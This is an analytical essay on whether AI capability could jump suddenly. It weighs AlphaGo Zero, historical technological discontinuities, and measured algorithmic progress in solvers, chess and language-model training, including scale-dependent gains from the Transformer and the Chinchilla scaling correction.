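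AlphaGo Zero learned by playing Go against itself. From each position, the program looked ahead and usually found better moves than its neural network had first suggested. Training then adjusted the network towards those moves, which made the next search better. According to Yudkowsky, it reached a superhuman level after three days, used four of Google's specialised AI chips, and was the strongest version of AlphaGo at the time.

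Greenblatt estimates from DeepMind's results that one version of DeepMind's system passed through the upper human range in about 25 hours. Between about hour 15 and hour 40 of training, its Elo rating rose from 2,400, around that of the 1,000th best human player, to 4,000, somewhat above the best. A player rated 1,600 points lower than an opponent should win about one game in 10,000. He cautions that times within one training run can make progress look misleadingly fast, and that the final version used a larger network and trained for much longer.

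Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the 2008 debate. Hanson had expected progress to come from accumulated knowledge and from components made by many specialised companies. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better as a result, and a single laboratory built it with a simpler design than its predecessors. Within about two years, computers went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. None of this required an AI to improve its own design. Yudkowsky added that he would have lost money betting against such rapid progress, because events were more extreme than his own position.

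He acknowledged that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system, where a program can generate all the experience it needs. But AlphaGo learned in three days what had taken people centuries. Anyone who still expected slow progress would have to believe that the wider world contains facts that are very hard to learn, even for an AI that learns this fast.

Hanson answered that the dispute was about whether one small system could outdo the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more simple and general tool, like the methods computers use to sort lists or fit a line to data, which also outperform humans. People solve most problems with complicated combinations of such tools, and the main difficulty is managing that complexity. He therefore thought that finding one more tool was weak evidence about whether a final one would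 let its discoverers overtake everybody. He agreed that neither view was easy to prove wrong, and thought the best evidence would be how complex broadly capable systems turn out to be.

Yudkowsky's argument about Go is stronger than Hanson's. A few changes to a learning method replaced a great deal of specialised knowledge, which Hanson's emphasis on details would lead one to doubt. But how sudden the progress looks depends partly on how it is measured. By 2013, Go programs had beaten professionals who gave them a head start of four stones, so they had already passed most of the amateur ranks. Unlike starting a company or testing a drug, Go also has exact rules and an unambiguous winner, and a computer can play millions of games in which mistakes do almost no harm.

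DeepMind's lead was also brief. The company published its method, whose simplicity helped rivals follow within months. In May 2018 Facebook released a Go program based on it that beat top professionals. A company that kept such a method secret might have stayed ahead for longer, but the simplicity that helped DeepMind advance quickly also makes a method easier for others to rediscover or steal.

Yudkowsky later said he was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity large neural networks needed to start generalising, and by how fast they improved with more compute. He took this as further evidence against Hanson. But he also found it more plausible that AI could remain for a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence, because developers could reach those levels by adding compute, without first setting off an explosion of self-improvement.

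## How often technology and software have jumped

AlphaGo Zero is a single case, and people discuss it because it was striking. Gradualists prefer to start from the base rate, meaning how often technologies in general have jumped, and use it as an initial estimate for AI. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, tried to measure this rate in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it updated until 2020.

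### Jumps in the history of technology

The researchers began with inventions that looked like candidates for a sudden jump, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. They drew these from their own knowledge, online searches and outside suggestions, for which they offered a bounty. For each invention they chose something measurable, such as the weight of cotton one person could gin in a day, and collected historical figures. This gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the price of books.

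The researchers measured each jump by working out how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equalled, then subtracting the time since the previous record. A record equal to 100 years of progress that comes five years after the last one is 95 years early. They counted a jump more than 10 years early as a discontinuity, and one more than 100 years early as a large discontinuity. Some trends were too short or noisy to give a clear prediction, so they also judged which jumps plainly departed from the earlier trend and labelled those "robust".

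| | Over 10 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 |
| Robust discontinuities | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 |
| Trends with at least one robust one | 16 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

One event can cause a jump in several trends, and ten events account for all 14 of the jumps that were both large and robust.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
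|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
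| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of explosives, weight for weight | About 7,000 |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

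Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a technological jump, and the largest jump in the table. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which is about 11 more doublings. At 500 years per doubling, those would have taken about 5,600 years, close to AI Impacts' figure. Extending the old trend as a straight line would give 3 million years instead.

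The size of the Great Eastern's jump depends just as much on the assumed trend. The ship weighed about five times as much as any before it, and was some 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. But the sizes of British warships fit a hyperbolic curve better, and on that curve the Great Eastern was 11 to 13 years ahead.

Katja Grace, the lead researcher, looked for what the largest jumps had in common. Her *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) lists four features that might explain the jump to nuclear weapons. Fission was a newly discovered phenomenon that releases far more energy than any chemical reaction. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. By the time physicists realised that a bomb was possible, it was already worth developing on a huge scale. A chain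 reaction also needs a critical mass, so a bomb with too little material hardly works at all.

This example only partly supports the argument that a small amount of code could cause a sudden jump in AI capability. A new principle made the jump possible, but applying it took one of the largest research projects in history rather than a small team with one insight.

Thresholds also explain the jumps in transatlantic travel speed. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liners in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. But aeroplanes lacked the range until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the liners. The transatlantic record therefore jumped in one day to reflect sixteen years of steady improvement in speed.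 Missiles caused a similar jump in 1957, because an unpowered projectile must already be moving at thousands of miles an hour to travel that far.

Other jumps came from unusual demand. The German army built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away and accepted poor accuracy and a small shell in exchange for range. Engineers could perhaps have built such a gun earlier, but nobody had wanted one. The Great Eastern was a commercial failure that never filled its holds.

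Whether an invention counts as a jump depends partly on what is measured. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. That was much faster than a ship for a short message, but a ship would have delivered anything over about 1,400 words sooner. AI Impacts found no clear evidence that nuclear weapons made explosive power cheaper. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in US syphilis deaths, which were already falling, partly because of an earlier and much more unpleasant drug. After the printing press, the number of books doubled every 43 years instead of every 104, but the number itself did not clearly jump.

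Jumps were most common in single features of a product, such as a ship's size or a building's height. The 16 trends of this kind had 4.6 discontinuities each on average, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Measures closer to the purpose of a product, such as cotton ginned per day, were much smoother. People rarely try to maximise one feature at the expense of the others, so one determined builder can break the record by a wide margin. General usefulness is closer to the purpose of AI than any single test score, so if AI follows this pattern, its usefulness should improve more smoothly than its test scores.

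### Reading the base rate

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its researchers describe their results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar technologies. But they may have missed some jumps, because they followed several trends for only part of each trend's history.

Even taken at face value, the results give more than one base rate. On average, a trend had a large, robust discontinuity in about 0.1 percent of years. Applied to AI, that rate implies about a 1 percent chance of one in the next decade. But about 14 percent of all the progress in these trends came from such jumps, so a particular level of performance had roughly a one-in-seven chance of arriving in one. The second figure seems the better starting point for estimating whether human-level AI will arrive in a jump, because the yearly rate includes long periods when almost nothing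 happened, and AI is not in such a period.

Both figures are for jumps worth at least a century of earlier progress, which is a very demanding standard in a fast field. If a quantity doubles every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a factor of a billion. A new method that made AI a thousand times as capable overnight would be only about three years ahead of that trend, and AI Impacts would not have counted it. A hard takeoff could be a few years' progress in weeks, so the rarity of century-sized jumps is weak evidence against one.

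Two of the 38 trends came from AI, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years. One was the strength of chess programs. The other was the error rate in ImageNet, an image-labelling contest that a neural network named AlexNet won by a wide margin in 2012. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) quotes an email from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who wrote that everyone else had an error rate of 25 percent, that the winners had 15, and that researchers in the field were stunned. By AI Impacts' method, AlexNet was only a few years ahead of its time, though that estimate is very rough because there were only two years of earlier results to extrapolate from. Both accounts can be true, since a jump of a few years is easily enough to surprise experts.

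Sharp changes in the rate of progress were also common. Grace counted 15 trends with at least one, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the highest temperature of superconduction rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. She warned that the pattern was a quick observation that needed checking. If the pattern holds, we should expect faster progress after a jump in AI capability. That would support fears of a hard takeoff more than the rarity of jumps counts against them.

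### Six fields of software

Hardware and physical objects may be poor guides to software, because a programmer can replace an entire program in an afternoon. Grace's earlier survey for Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute covered six areas in which people had measured algorithmic progress.

| Field | Measure | Rate of progress | Share due to algorithms | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
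| Boolean satisfiability (SAT) | Time to solve contest problems | 5 to 15 percent a year | Most of it, as hardware changed little | Very uneven between problems |
| Chess and Go | Elo rating; handicap stones | About 50 points a year; about one stone a year | About half | Fairly smooth over several years, with a large chess jump in 2008 |
| Factoring | Digits in the largest number factored | About 5.5 digits a year | Unclear, as computing time grew about 10,000-fold | Fairly steady |
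| Physics simulations | Effective computing speed | Exponential growth | About half | Ambiguous |
| Operations research | Time to solve mixed-integer problems | Speed doubled about once a year | All, as hardware was fixed | Some releases gained over five times as much as others |
| Machine learning | Accuracy in speech, translation and vision | Shrinking gains in percentage points | Not separated | A few sudden gains in vision |

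Overall, Grace estimated that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware, so a field that gained ten doublings in performance from faster chips would have gained another five to ten from better programs. She described the improvements as mostly incremental, forming a relatively smooth curve on a scale of years.

The average improvement on SAT problems hides large differences between them. Solving a SAT problem means determining whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a long list of logical conditions, which engineers do to check chip designs. Grace compared the best times on 189 problems that appeared in consecutive contests, two years apart. On average, the later programs needed 35 percent less time. But some problems took almost as long as before, some took a tiny fraction of the time, and a few took up to ten times longer. Times improved most on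 problems that had initially been slow to solve.

Her survey also reproduces a comparison by the SAT researcher João Marques-Silva that shows a far larger step. A 1994 program named Posit took 311 seconds on one problem, while Grasp, from 1996, solved it in 0.02 seconds, about 15,000 times faster. On two others, Posit found no answer in 30 minutes and Grasp finished within 35 seconds. Marques-Silva had helped to write Grasp, which popularised a technique called clause learning. When the program runs into a contradiction, it works out which choices caused it and adds a rule against repeating them. A jump like this is close to what a believer in key insights would predict. However, five of the nine problems in the comparison were too hard for both programs, and two of those were still too hard for the best program of 2008.

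Grace warned that people tend to report on fields where progress has been fast. The physics figures came from a document that argued for more funding of simulations. Contests with published rules are more reliable than examples chosen afterwards, but they too measure qualities that are easy to score, which programmers may improve faster than other qualities.

The machine-learning entry is the most outdated. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist whom Grace quotes, thought in 2012 that vision and language software tended to plateau well below human ability and then improve extremely slowly. AI Impacts later added a note that the survey's findings had not been updated since 2013 and that machine learning had sped up. Anyone who extended the 2012 curves would have badly underestimated what language models can do. That counts against extrapolation as a method, whether or not the later progress came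 in jumps.

### The 43,000-fold improvement

The best-known figure for software progress is the claim that algorithms for linear programming became 43,000 times as fast in 15 years, while computers became 1,000 times as fast. Linear programming is the problem of choosing the best values for many quantities under a set of limits, such as how much of each product a factory should make with the workers and materials it has.

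A 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology made the figure famous. An online discussion, *does progress in algorithms beat progress in hardware*, quotes the report's example of a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about one minute in 2003. That is a speedup of about 43 million times, with a factor of 1,000 from hardware and 43,000 from algorithms. Since 43,000 lies between 2^15 and 2^16, better algorithms doubled the speed slightly more than once a year over those 15 years.

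The council got the example from Martin Grötschel, an optimisation expert in Berlin, who also used it in a 2009 talk. It concerns one planning problem, and Grace thought he had very likely chosen it because the speedup was large. The council called it "just one example".

A broader test supports a similar rate for a related kind of problem, called mixed-integer problems, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to buy. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites results for 1,892 of these problems, with successive versions of commercial solvers running on the same hardware. Speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years, a total speedup of almost 700,000 times. The trend was surprisingly steady, partly because it averages over many problems of different difficulty.

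One release increased solver speed almost tenfold over the previous version, equal to about three and a half years of progress at a doubling time of 13 months. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reproduces the chart that shows this jump, which covers 1990 to 2019 and is by Robert Bixby, who developed two of the leading solvers.

This release, which Bixby labels "Mining Theoretical Backlog", mainly added cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out fractional answers without ruling out any whole-number ones. Ralph Gomory had published a method for generating them in 1958, but for decades most people thought it useless in practice. The largest step in the record therefore came from programmers finally making an old idea work, along with several supporting features. A company that had done this in secret would have gained a real lead, but its rivals would have had access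 to the same published idea.

Progress since then looks slower. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes a comparison by Koch and colleagues of solvers from around 2001 and 2020. They estimated that algorithms had become about 9 times as fast for linear programming and about 50 times as fast for mixed-integer problems. For linear programming, that is one doubling every six years, compared with one a year in Grötschel's example. These averages understate the gain because they leave out problems that the old solvers could not finish in a reasonable time.

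*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives a larger range for mixed-integer solvers, between a thousandfold and a millionfold since the early 2000s, but this includes the gain from faster hardware. It attributes the progress to decades of small improvements in many parts of the solver rather than to any single technique. This closely matches the gradualist view of software. The release with a tenfold gain in Bixby's chart is compatible with that view, since a tenfold gain is a small part of a 700,000-fold one.

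### A survey of 113 problems

The advisory council had concluded from linear solvers that, in many areas, better algorithms had brought far larger gains than faster processors. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, objected that one example can't support this. To study algorithms in general, they assembled 113 "families" from 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers. Each family contains the algorithms that give exact solutions to one problem, such as sorting a list.

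They counted a new algorithm as an improvement if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem than before. One example problem is finding the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest total. The table gives the approximate number of steps for a list of a million numbers.

| Year | Growth in steps | Steps for a million numbers | Gain over the previous method |
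|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | n³ | 10^18 | |
| Within two years | n² | 10^12 | 1,000,000-fold |
| Within two years | n log n | 2 × 10^7 | 50,000-fold |
| 1982 | n | 10^6 | 20-fold |

Three improvements over five years made the problem a trillion times easier. Progress then stopped because a program must read the list to find the answer, and reading it takes n steps.

This pattern of a few large steps was normal. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, and Sherry and Thompson contrast these "large, but infrequent" gains with the smooth progress of hardware. Just under half the families showed little or no improvement, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, mostly because a new algorithm replaced exponential growth in the number of steps with much slower growth. For a problem of size 100, an algorithm that takes 2^n steps needs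 about 10^30, which no computer could finish, while one that takes n³ steps needs a million, which a computer can finish in a moment.

The gains also depend on scale. For problems of size 1,000, only 18 percent of algorithm families had improved faster than hardware, compared with 43 percent for problems of size one billion. A better algorithm may therefore look unimpressive in a small experiment but be very valuable on a large computer.

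This appears to be the best evidence in the software record for jumps, though there are reasons to discount it. The individual algorithms are short, often a page or less, so a small amount of code did sometimes bring a millionfold gain. But the first algorithm in a family is often brute force, and beating it by a factor of a million may only mean that nobody had tried very hard. The count also includes only improvements in the growth rate. It leaves out the many small refinements that occupy working programmers, which makes progress appear to come in larger, rarer steps. Finally, the survey covers only exact answers to exactly stated problems, which excludes most of what neural networks do.

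Sherry and Thompson's results can be reconciled with the solver records because a solver combines dozens of algorithms and is run on thousands of different problems. A large gain in one component greatly speeds up some problems and doesn't affect others, so the average speed rises slightly. General AI would resemble a solver if it needs many components. If it has a simple core, it would be more like one of Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families, where the next improvement might bring a twofold or a millionfold gain.

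### Old programs on new computers

A more direct way to separate software progress from hardware progress is to run programs on computers from another period. For *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran modern SAT solvers on 20-year-old computers and 20-year-old solvers on modern ones. The two combinations solved similar numbers of problems, so two decades of better software helped at least as much as two decades of better hardware. Clause learning was already the dominant technique by the late 1990s, so the comparison starts after what may have been the field's largest step.

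A writer with the username hippke did something similar for chess in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Hippke estimated that a modern program, Stockfish 8, could play at Kasparov's level on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994. He simulated older hardware by limiting how many positions Stockfish could examine, had it play 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and older programs, and worked out which processor each limit corresponded to. The better software reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most, equivalent to slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

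This is a real example of hardware overhang, a situation in which existing computers could do much more if someone wrote a better program. Had Stockfish appeared in 1994, computer chess would have advanced by several years overnight, on desktop machines people already owned. Proponents of the hard takeoff view fear a similar jump in general intelligence. But programmers developed Stockfish through thousands of changes, many of which they tested by playing huge numbers of games on computers far faster than those of 1994. The fact that the finished program could run on an old machine doesn't mean anyone could have developed it on one.

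In the reverse test, hippke's *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* gave an old program more and more computing power, and its rating rose by less and less until the gain approached zero. Better software had also made programs better at using fast hardware. Statements that half of the progress in chess came from algorithms are only approximate, because the gains from algorithms and hardware depend on each other.

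The ratings rose smoothly for decades. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports no jump equal to ten years of progress, and only one equal to four years, in 2008. That jump is partly an artefact, because the Swedish association that keeps the ratings moved some programs to faster computers at about the time a new version of the program Rybka took the lead. Part of it was real, since other rating lists also recorded a jump without a change in hardware. Grace observed that nearly all the progress between 2006 and 2013 came at that point, which an average of 50 points a year doesn't show.

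### Whether AI should be an exception

Most of these records measure how quickly a program solves a problem that people had already defined. A solver that plans production a million times faster still can't write a letter. Speed and ability are not completely separate, since a problem that would take 82 years to solve is out of reach and one that takes a minute isn't. But researchers' averages tend to miss the change from one to the other. Grace had to exclude problems that a program had failed to finish in time from her average rates for SAT, which left out the problems that went from impossible to possible. The smooth curves are good evidence of how quickly programs get faster at what they can already do, but weaker evidence of how new abilities appear.

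Gradualists reply that advocates of a jump still have to explain why AI would be an exception. Even among trends that AI Impacts picked because they seemed likely to contain jumps, most progress came in ordinary steps, as one would expect from Christiano's argument about slightly worse versions. A story about how a jump could happen is not enough, because people can tell one about almost any technology. This demand seems fair, but it shifts the burden of proof without settling the question, since nuclear weapons were an exception and physicists had good reasons to expect that jump.

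Byrnes's forecast resembles the past exceptions in one way. Missiles set no records for crossing the Atlantic while they lacked the range, then beat aeroplanes by a factor of more than 30. The brain-like AI he envisions would likewise trail language models before overtaking them. Grace pointed out that someone who had watched the speed of rockets, and not just the transatlantic record, could have seen the jump coming. Someone could do the same for brain-like AI only if its early versions had some measurable quality that improved steadily. Byrnes expects them to do nothing of interest until the last part is in place, in which case there would be no such trend to watch.

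However, many past jumps came in neglected areas, and AI is no longer neglected. Few people had tried to build very tall structures before the pyramids or very large guns before 1918, whereas AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year and test every promising change. The data don't yet confirm that jumps are rarer when more people work directly on improving a measure, which Grace listed as an open question.

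The software records also give some evidence of how long a leader stays ahead. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes a test of SAT solvers from 2016 to 2020 on the same 400 problems and hardware. The best solvers hardly improved between 2016 and 2018, then improved a great deal in 2019 and again in 2020. In 2019, even the median solver beat the best from every earlier year, and the median solver of 2020 was almost as good as the winner of 2019. Rivals in this field therefore needed about a year to absorb a large improvement. But the contest's organisers publish the entrants' code, whereas an AI company with a decisive new method would have good reason to keep it secret.

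## How AI training methods have improved, and in what size of steps

Researchers measure algorithmic progress in AI by how much the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls over time. Comparing language models directly is harder than timing an old and a new SAT solver on the same problem, because a newer model is usually also larger. If a 2023 method needs a third of the compute that a 2022 method needed for the same score, training has become three times as efficient. A 2023 model trained with 10^22 operations has an "effective compute" of 3 × 10^22, counted in 2022 operations.

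Researchers measured progress in image recognition fairly directly by retraining well-known open-source networks and recording how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner. Gundlach and colleagues recount that the compute required fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months.

### Estimates of the rate

Estimates for language models mostly rely on published results. *Algorithmic progress in language models* used 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles or in the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. A model's "loss" is its average error on this test. In simplified form, the researchers fitted the equation

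loss = A ÷ (effective weights)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

where A, B, α and β are constants. The effective quantities grow by a fixed percentage each year even if the real ones stay the same, so a network of 100 million weights might perform like a network of 200 million from two years earlier. Training compute is roughly proportional to weights multiplied by data, which means that the doublings add up. If effective weights double every two years and effective data every year, effective compute doubles one and a half times a year, or once every eight months.

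The researchers' fitted model estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is roughly a threefold gain each year, and it became the standard figure. The researchers also compared progress before and after various years to see whether the pace had changed. Progress was much faster after the start of 2017, but other dividing years made little difference, and they saw no strong evidence of a drastic acceleration.

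Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain from better methods, or about 14 doublings. Over the same period, developers increased the compute they used by about a million-fold, or 20 doublings. But no pair of models in the data shows even a 10,000-fold gain from better methods, and the researchers warned against concluding that modern methods could make a tiny model match a huge one.

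Two newer estimates appeared in December 2025. One is from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which uses benchmark results. Most benchmarks stop being useful within a few years because the best models get nearly everything right, so the paper introduces a statistical model that places AI systems and benchmarks on one scale. Two systems can then be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The paper's main method gives a sixfold gain a year, with a range of 2 to 50 for different families of models.

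*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, uses a simpler method. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that set a new record for reaching that level with the least compute. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and 60-fold a year in an average weighted toward the lines the author trusted more.

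| Period and measure | Gain per year | Time to halve the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2023, predicting text | 3-fold | 8.4 months |
| Many benchmarks on one scale | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| 2023–2025, an index of benchmarks, median | 16-fold | 2.9 months |
| 2023–2025, the same index, weighted average | 60-fold | 2 months |

The estimates differ partly because the threefold figure covers only the initial training on text, while the later ones include some of the gain from what developers do afterwards, such as training a model to reason at length. Benchmarks also measure skills that developers deliberately train for, which can improve faster than a model's ability to predict ordinary text.

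Catch-up progress reduces the compute needed to reach a level that somebody has already reached, which can be much easier than reaching a new one. In distillation, for example, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. A review published by Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 percent of the original's ability with 3 percent of its training compute. Researchers usually count only the compute for the small model, so this looks like a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency. But somebody had to train the large model before anyone could make DistilBERT. Rapid catch-up progress is therefore better evidence that followers can catch up with a leader than that a leader can pull ahead.

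Small samples add further uncertainty. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from this one pair would give a fivefold gain every month, or 244 million-fold a year. Anson Ho, who wrote the review and was a lead author of both the threefold and sixfold estimates, also concedes that his earlier work had a problem, because it assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill showed that dropping this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

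Ho's own guess, including all stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. That range is too wide for a precise forecast, but even its lower end is faster than computer chips usually improve. None of these rates shows whether progress came from many small ideas or a few large ones, because a smooth curve fitted to scattered points looks the same in both cases.

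### Looking for the 22,000-fold gain

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the individual improvements that make up the 22,000-fold gain. In experiments called ablations, they replaced the newer components of a small modern network (3.6 million weights) with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss.

Most of the components mattered little. A newer function inside each layer improved efficiency by 17 percent, a better way of encoding word order by 44 percent, and a change in where the network rescales its numbers by 87 percent. Different schedules for lowering the learning rate changed efficiency by less than 5 percent.

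The gains were smaller still in combination. Multiplying the separate results for four of the components gives an expected improvement of about 3.5 times, but the modern network was only 1.33 times as efficient as one with all four old parts. The researchers compare testing an old part in a modern network to putting a Model T Ford's engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test exaggerates the modern engine's importance.

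They also compared the complete modern network, a Transformer like nearly all current language models, with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language before 2017. At this small size, the Transformer's total advantage was only six- to eightfold. Published estimates for improvements they had not tested added less than another factor of ten. The combined gain was therefore under 100-fold, compared with 22,000-fold.

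### Why the gain depends on scale

Gundlach and colleagues found the missing gains when they trained larger networks. The Transformer was roughly six times as efficient as the LSTM with about 10^15 operations, and it was 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. A change whose benefit grows with compute is called a scale-dependent innovation.

The effect follows from the slopes of two curves. For both designs, the researchers subtracted a loss of 1.9, which they took to be the unavoidable minimum for this kind of text, and fitted the rest to a power of the compute C:

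LSTM: remaining loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: remaining loss = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

With these exponents, a hundredfold increase in compute reduces the LSTM's remaining loss by 27 percent and the Transformer's by 35 percent. Because loss falls so slowly, an LSTM needs a great deal of extra compute to make up even a small difference. Setting the two expressions equal shows that the compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093 ÷ 0.067, or about 1.39. Each hundredfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage in compute by about six.

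| Operations used to train the Transformer | How many times as many an LSTM would need |
|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6 |
| 10^17 | 37 |
| 10^19 | 220 |
| 10^21 | 1,300 |
| 10^23 | 7,900 |

These figures follow from the rounded exponents, and the last three rows lie beyond the range of the experiments. One plausible reason for the pattern is that an LSTM processes one word at a time and has to compress the earlier text into a fixed-size summary, while a Transformer has direct access to the earlier words. A small network of either kind with little training makes poor use of those words, but a large Transformer can learn to use details that an LSTM would have lost.

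The second scale-dependent innovation was a correction to a rule of thumb. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on making the network larger. Under their rule, a hundredfold increase in compute meant about 29 times as many weights but only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind found in its Chinchilla work that both should grow at about the same rate, or roughly tenfold each. The two rules lead to nearly the same choices at around 10^20 operations. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2 at that scale, but by 3.4 at 10^22 and about 7 at 10^23. This gain came from changing numbers in the settings and required no new kind of network.

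In total, the researchers can account for a 3,360-fold gain, down from 6,930-fold in an earlier version of the paper. The two scale-dependent changes supply roughly nine-tenths of the doublings that make up this gain.

The total is very sensitive to the gap between the exponents. When the researchers varied that gap by a quarter in either direction, while keeping performance at 10^16 operations as measured, the total ranged from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold. Ho objects that they extrapolate across five orders of magnitude, from experiments that stopped below 10^17 operations for the LSTM. They also did little to tune the LSTM at larger sizes, and better settings might narrow the gap. The direction of the effect seems much more certain than its size, because the effect was already visible within the range they tested.

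The measured rate of progress also depends on the method used as a baseline and the amount of compute. If developers stopped inventing anything and trained the same kind of Transformer with more compute each year, their methods would appear to improve by about 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with a simpler Transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the earlier version of the figures to compare progress at different scales. At the scale of the leading models, methods improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025. With compute held at 10^18 operations throughout, they improved only 155-fold, almost all of it from the switch to the Transformer.

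### A few ideas that needed compute

This record supports the view that progress comes from a few key insights. Thousands of researchers worked on language models for a decade, yet two ideas account for most of the measured gain in training efficiency. Both take very little code. The core of a Transformer fits into Karpathy's 200 lines, and the Chinchilla correction changes a few numbers. The record counts against Hanson's view that architecture matters much less than getting many details right, since the details that Gundlach and colleagues tested produced very little gain in total.

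Yet neither idea produced a large jump when it was introduced. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the Transformer improved performance as much as a 7.2-fold increase in compute would have. The table converts this and other steps into years of progress, assuming the standard threefold gain a year.

| Change | Estimated gain | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 7-fold (3 to 46) | 1.8 (1.1 to 3.5) |
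| Chinchilla correction, at the scale of large models in the early 2020s | 2- to 4-fold | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Mixture of experts, which runs only part of the network for each word | About 2-fold | 0.6 |
| Early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering | About 10-fold | 2.1 |

AI Impacts set its threshold for a discontinuity at ten years of progress in one step, which by this measure would need a gain of about 59,000-fold. Nothing in the table comes close, although the estimates are uncertain. Forethought cites one paper that estimates a 7-fold gain from mixture of experts with 10^22 operations and another that estimates a 20-fold gain with 10^20, which would make this a scale-dependent innovation too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that AI companies often find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold, and occasionally 10-fold, as quoted in *The nature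 of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

The Transformer's advantage then grew over several years as developers bought more chips. The 2017 paper describing it was public, and rivals adopted the design while the advantage was still modest. This fits the gradualist picture of a useful but unimpressive first version that improves in public view. It also suggests that premise 3 can hold without premise 4, because the code was short and the important insights were few, but the results arrived at the pace of investment in hardware.

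If nobody had thought of the Transformer until developers were training LSTMs with enormous amounts of compute, then on the fitted curves, switching a training run of 10^23 operations to the new design would have produced a gain of about 7,900-fold. That equals eight years of progress at the standard rate. This is a version of Bostrom's missing insight in which compute, instead of the system's other components, accumulates before the discovery.

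Forethought argues that such a delay is unlikely to last, because a scale-dependent idea becomes easier to notice as compute grows. If a good Transformer would be a thousand times as efficient as an LSTM, a badly built one might still be a hundred times as efficient, and researchers could hardly miss that. Also, probably no one would have paid for such large training runs if LSTMs had been the best architecture available.

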